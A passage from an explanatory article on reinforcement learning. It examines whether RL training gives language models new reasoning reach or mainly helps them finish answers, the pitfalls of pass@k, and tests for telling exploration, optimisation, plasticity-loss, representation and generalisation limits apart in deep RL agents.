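- finishing, which is completing an answer before the limit on its length;
- reliability, which is being right more often once finished;
- reach, which is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in the other direction.

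Subtracting the reverse count matters because a model can fail all eight attempts by bad luck, even on a problem it can solve. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 43% chance of failing all eight.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers accounted for 82% of the change. Given enough tokens to finish, the starting models closed most of that part of the gap themselves. Reliability rose in all 16 cases where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers during training. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only five held up after more sampling and a close reading of the answers.

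These figures may understate new reach, because a problem counts only if the starting model finishes all eight attempts. Between a tenth and a third of the improvement came from problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes left unfinished. Even with 64,000 tokens, it solved fewer than half of the ones the trained model got right. If these problems counted as new, the reach of ProRL's second version would be 6.7 points. That model trained for 3,000 steps and accounts for two of the five confirmed physics successes, so long training may matter. But across the released models, the number of training steps did not predict reach.

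Yang also tried adding knowledge, including hints and a teacher's full solutions, to an 8-billion-parameter model while training it on physics problems it almost never solved. In the four versions where the test worked, the model did no better on new problems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not help with other hard problems. The experiment was small, with at most 60 updates, so a longer run might give a different result.

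### What pass@k can measure

Guessing can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt. It would get the right answer at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model that can narrow the range would do better than this, even without knowing how to solve the problem.

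Counting lucky guesses as correct favours models with more varied answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Some of the base model's progress at large k may therefore be luck, and only checking the reasoning can separate lucky answers from real solutions. Yue and colleagues examined reasoning as well as final answers, so the possibility of lucky guesses does not by itself refute their conclusion.

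A language model gives every possible token some probability. Unless the sampling method rules out unlikely tokens, any response will appear eventually, so pass@k approaches 100% for every solvable problem as k grows, even for a network with random weights. A claim that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 0.03%, and it needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes the problem solvable in practice, even though the base model could already produce the solution on rare occasions. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how one defines ability. The exploration limit concerns whether training can find the rare success, and with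 sparse rewards alone it usually can't.

Making each step more reliable can also make a long problem solvable. Suppose a proof needs 300 independent steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 53 trillion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate to 99.9% per step, it would succeed 74% of the time. In a pass@k test, this improvement would look like a new ability on the long proof but only like better reliability on short problems, because the base model could already do each step.

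### Small models and open problems

Most of these experiments use open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and modest amounts of training. In 2026, much larger systems from the leading laboratories solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. No one had written down those solutions, so the systems cannot have copied them from their training data. The small gains in reach that Yang measured therefore do not reflect a general limit on what systems built from language models can discover.

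However, the open problems do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Frontier systems also benefit from more pretraining, and they can use tools, divide a problem among many agents and make very many attempts. If a checker can recognise a correct proof, a system could find one by best-of-N sampling, using steps that its base model already produced occasionally. That would be consistent both with Yue and colleagues' account and with reinforcement learning having made long chains of reasoning reliable enough to finish.

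To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and number of attempts at the same open problems. The effect of scale is unclear from the released models. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach on physics than any model below that size. Some of that difference arose because the grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. A more lenient grader cut the largest model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4.

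## How can one tell which limit a particular learner has reached?

Poor exploration, a network that is too small and a failure of training can all produce the same low score. To tell them apart, researchers change one part of the problem at a time and see whether performance improves, though each of these tests can be misleading.

### Imitating an expert

Policy distillation can test whether a learner's network is able to represent a better policy. If a network with the same architecture is trained to copy an expert and plays about as well as that expert, limits on representation don't explain why the learner plays worse. The test has to score the copy's play, because a copy can agree closely with the expert and still have serious weaknesses. A copy that picks the wrong move 1% of the time makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step episodes.

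A poor result, like that of the compressed driving networks, is harder to interpret because the training data may have left out situations the copy needs to handle. The expert may also have a memory that the copy lacks.

Even a good result doesn't show that the network is large enough to learn the policy by itself. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), Fu, Kumar and colleagues used eight small environments in which they could calculate the optimal Q. They gave Q-learning every state and action with exact targets, so missing data could not explain a failure. Small networks still fell well short of the best approximation to the optimal Q that they could represent. Like Rusu and colleagues, Fu and colleagues suggest that the network needs spare capacity for the intermediate functions it must represent before the final one.

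### Comparing an agent with its own best episodes

An agent that has never had a good episode probably has an exploration problem, while one that has had many but still plays badly on average may have failed to learn from them.

Berseth turns this comparison into a measurement. His experience-optimal policy is the best policy the agent could achieve with the experience it has collected. In a deterministic environment, he estimates its return from the single best episode, because repeating the same actions always gives the same result. Where chance plays a part, he averages the top 5% of episodes, using either the whole of training or only recent experience. The normalised gap is

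(best − learned) / (best − initial)

where "best" is the return of the experience-optimal policy, "learned" is the current policy's average return, and "initial" is the average return before training. With invented returns of 300, 120 and 20, the gap is 180/280, or 0.64. Training has captured only 36% of the improvement that the best episodes show to be possible. A gap of 0 means that the agent plays as well as in its best episodes, and a gap of 1 means that it plays no better than before training. If an agent has never opened a combination lock, all three returns are zero and the ratio is undefined, but the lack of any success already points to exploration.

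Berseth tested PPO and DQN with four random seeds. The environments included MinAtar (a set of simplified Atari games), full Atari games, the survival game Craftax, and continuous control tasks such as Half-Cheetah. The best experience was typically two to three times better than the learned policy. On five Atari games that represent the full collection, the normalised gap was 0.68. The gap was similar whether he took the best experience from recent episodes or from all of training, so the agents were still having good episodes regularly. In many environments, more training did not close the gap. On Half-Cheetah, which standard algorithms now learn easily, PPO had almost no gap.

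Berseth concludes that optimisation is often a bigger obstacle than exploration. But his measure leaves out the gap between the best episodes and the optimum. If the optimal return in the invented example were 10,000, matching the best episodes would add 180 points and leave another 9,700 to discover. On Montezuma's Revenge, the measured gap was large because the learned policy scored near zero while many episodes scored much higher. Yet Go-Explore's far higher scores on that game suggest that exploration was a severe limit too.

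Adding RND's novelty bonus improved returns but widened the gap. Berseth takes this as a sign that the agents could not fully learn from their better experience. But the gap can widen even when an agent plays better. If a bonus raised the best return from 300 to 600 and the learned return from 120 to 200, the normalised gap would grow from 0.64 to 0.69. The bonus also rewards the agent for something other than scoring points.

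Larger networks also widened the gap. On two Atari games, BattleZone and Name This Game, DQN's gap was much larger with an 18-layer network than with the usual three convolutional layers. On Half-Cheetah, PPO's gap grew as Berseth increased the number of layers from 4 to 256. The larger Atari networks produced good episodes but did not learn to repeat them, which suggests that size hindered optimisation rather than exploration.

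### Were the best episodes just lucky?

The top 5% of episodes will have higher returns than the average episode even if the agent has learned everything it can. Suppose a policy's returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 50. Its top 5% of episodes average about 223. If the initial return was 20, the normalised gap would be 0.51 even though the agent had nothing left to learn.

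In reply, Berseth points to deterministic versions of two MinAtar games, Breakout and Space Invaders, where the best episode still scored well above the learned policy's average. An agent in these versions can replay its best sequence of actions and get the same score every time, so luck in the environment cannot explain the gap.

The agent's own random actions are another source of luck, since a single one can ruin a good run. When Berseth removed this action noise, the learned policy did well in both Breakout and Space Invaders. In Breakout it came close to the top 5% of episodes, so much of the gap there was due to the noise rather than poor learning. In Space Invaders, Berseth notes in a shorter account of the work, a large difference from the best episode remained. But PPO did worse without the noise on Half-Cheetah and Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because the agent quickly reached unfamiliar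 states.

Another way to measure the effect of luck would be to freeze the learned policy and run it for many more episodes with its usual noise. If the top 5% of those episodes were as good as the best episodes from training, the gap would mostly be due to chance.

### Starting again with fresh weights

Giving an old agent's data to a fresh network can show whether the old weights are the problem. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained SAC to make a four-legged robot run, using nine gradient updates per environment step. The agent performed poorly, but a new agent with the same design that started with the failed agent's replay memory improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent's data was therefore useful, although the new agent also gathered data of its own. Training only on the old data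 would be a stricter test, but a failure could wrongly suggest that the data was inadequate, because the passive agents in the tandem experiments often failed even with good data.

A fresh network's success also doesn't show why the old one failed. Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting to early experience. In another of their experiments, an agent that was updated 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions could not recover even after almost a million new transitions.

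Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated that experiment on a simpler task and found that the Q-values had grown out of control, even for actions in the data. A network that had merely overfitted would get the values of those actions right. When they rescaled the value network's features to a fixed length, an agent given the same kind of early training began learning immediately afterwards, without a reset.

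Impossible Q-values are a warning sign. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no discounted return can exceed 100. A Q-value in the thousands must be wrong, even allowing for the small bonus that SAC adds for random behaviour. In the noisy humanoid task that Bordne and Biedenkapp studied, agents often failed even though their Q-values had not diverged and they had lost only a little plasticity, so failure can have other causes.

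### Restoring plasticity without changing behaviour

A reset changes how the agent behaves, and therefore what data it gathers next. Any improvement could come from better exploration instead of restored plasticity. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They freeze the network's last layers and add two identical sets of new layers with random weights. Only one of the new sets can learn:

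output = old layers + trainable new layers − frozen new layers

Plasticity injection adds new layers that cancel out at first, so the agent's behaviour does not change when they are added. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. If the agent then improves faster than an untouched copy, plasticity loss is the likely explanation.

The team tried this with Double-DQN on 57 Atari games and sorted the results by eye. Injection gave a consistent improvement in 12 games and a minor one in 18, made little difference in 24, and reduced performance in 3. In Phoenix, where the original agent had stopped improving, injection doubled the final return. Varying the time of injection suggested that the agent had lost plasticity after about 25 million frames.

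In Assault, the agent got stuck at about 2,800 points, and injection did not help. Enemies start coming from the sides at around that score, but the agent had learned to shoot only upwards because shooting left or right had never been useful. The researchers concluded that the obstacle was exploration.

An agent can have plasticity loss even if plasticity injection does not improve its performance. *FIRE* (2026) reports that injection performed poorly on Atari games and control tasks in which plasticity loss was severe. Injection also keeps the old layers, so it preserves any values that have already diverged. Injecting plasticity into one part of an agent at a time can help locate the problem. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested the policy and value networks separately in this way on two robot tasks, and traced the main problem to the value network.

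The remedy that works may not show which limit a learner has reached, because many remedies affect several problems at once. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), general methods such as layer normalisation can also improve exploration and reduce the overestimation of values. Changing how an agent explores can affect plasticity too. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of random noise in PPO's actions significantly affected how much plasticity the network lost.

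### Starting near the reward

Starting episodes close to the goal, as in the backward algorithm, makes exploration much easier. If an agent learns when it starts there but not when it starts at the beginning, exploration is probably the limit.

However, a later start also shortens the chain of value estimates that bootstrapping must build. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep the original starting point and add successful full-length episodes to the replay memory. If the agent still fails, it had some difficulty besides finding the reward.

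When no one can choose the starting point, changing the length of the task gives a similar clue. In the diving example from Osband and colleagues, going from 10 rows to 20 roughly doubles the number of episodes a good explorer needs, but multiplies the number random exploration needs by about 1,000.

Adding an exploration bonus is a weaker test, because it may not produce the kind of exploration the task needs. When language models were trained on hard reasoning problems in *POPE* (2026), an entropy bonus barely changed the share of problems they failed in all eight attempts. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems did not solve this either, because strategies from the easy problems did not carry over. Supplying the first part of a correct solution is the language-model equivalent of starting near the reward. Measuring pass@k beforehand shows how often the model succeeds without that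 help.

### Moving to new levels

An agent that does well in training but badly on new levels has probably learned something too specific to the training levels, but the new levels may also be harder. Training a second agent on the new levels, with the same network and algorithm, shows whether they are learnable. The second agent should then be tested on a third set of levels, since it could have memorised the ones it trained on.

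An agent can also score well on new levels without having learned the intended goal. The CoinRun agents, for example, would pass new levels as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end. A test therefore needs levels where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different behavior, and a suitable baseline for the score, such as an agent that only runs right.

### Can the environment reveal the limit in advance?

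For small environments, researchers can calculate several measures of difficulty before training an agent. One is the diameter, the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. Another is the sum of 1/Δ over the suboptimal actions, where Δ is how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state. Small differences add more to the sum because they take more data to detect. An action worse by 0.01 adds 100, while one worse by 0.5 adds 2.

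Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, tested whether these measures, along with the effective horizon, predict how well deep learners perform. They built a library, Pharos, that can show an agent the same environment as an image or as a list of numbers describing the state. They trained DQN on small gridworlds and on versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states, then fitted linear models to predict DQN's regret, the reward it lost during training compared with optimal play.

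| Environments in the model | Share of variation in regret explained |
|---|---|
| All, with both input types | 9% |
| All, images only | 30% |
| All, lists of numbers only | 60% |
| One type of environment at a time | 42% to 96% |

The measures assume that an agent learns about each state separately, as it would with a table. A neural network can apply what it learns about avoiding cars in one lane of Freeway to the other lanes, but it can also confuse states that need different actions. The type of input therefore affects how well the agent does, even when the game's rules stay the same. DQN did worse with images than with lists of numbers in the simplest gridworlds, but better with images in Freeway and Breakout.

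Conserva and colleagues call this representation hardness, but the result does not show that either network was too small to represent a good policy. The two input types also used different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the input. The study included only four types of environment, although PPO's results correlated closely with DQN's (0.81). For now, these measures cannot replace tests on the agent itself.

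### Choosing a test

| Symptom | Likely limit | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot copy an expert, even with varied data | Representation | Add memory or enlarge the network, then repeat the imitation |
| A small network copies an expert well but Q-learning fails | Capacity for intermediate value functions | Repeat Q-learning with a larger network |
| The agent has never had a good episode | Exploration | Start episodes near the reward |
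| Good episodes are common but average play is poor | Optimisation, unless the episodes were lucky | Remove action noise and replay the best actions in a deterministic version |
| Learning stalls, but a fresh network learns from the same data | Plasticity loss or diverging values | Check for impossible Q-values, then try plasticity injection |
| The agent does well in training but badly on new levels | Generalisation | Train on more varied levels and test on levels that separate the possible goals |
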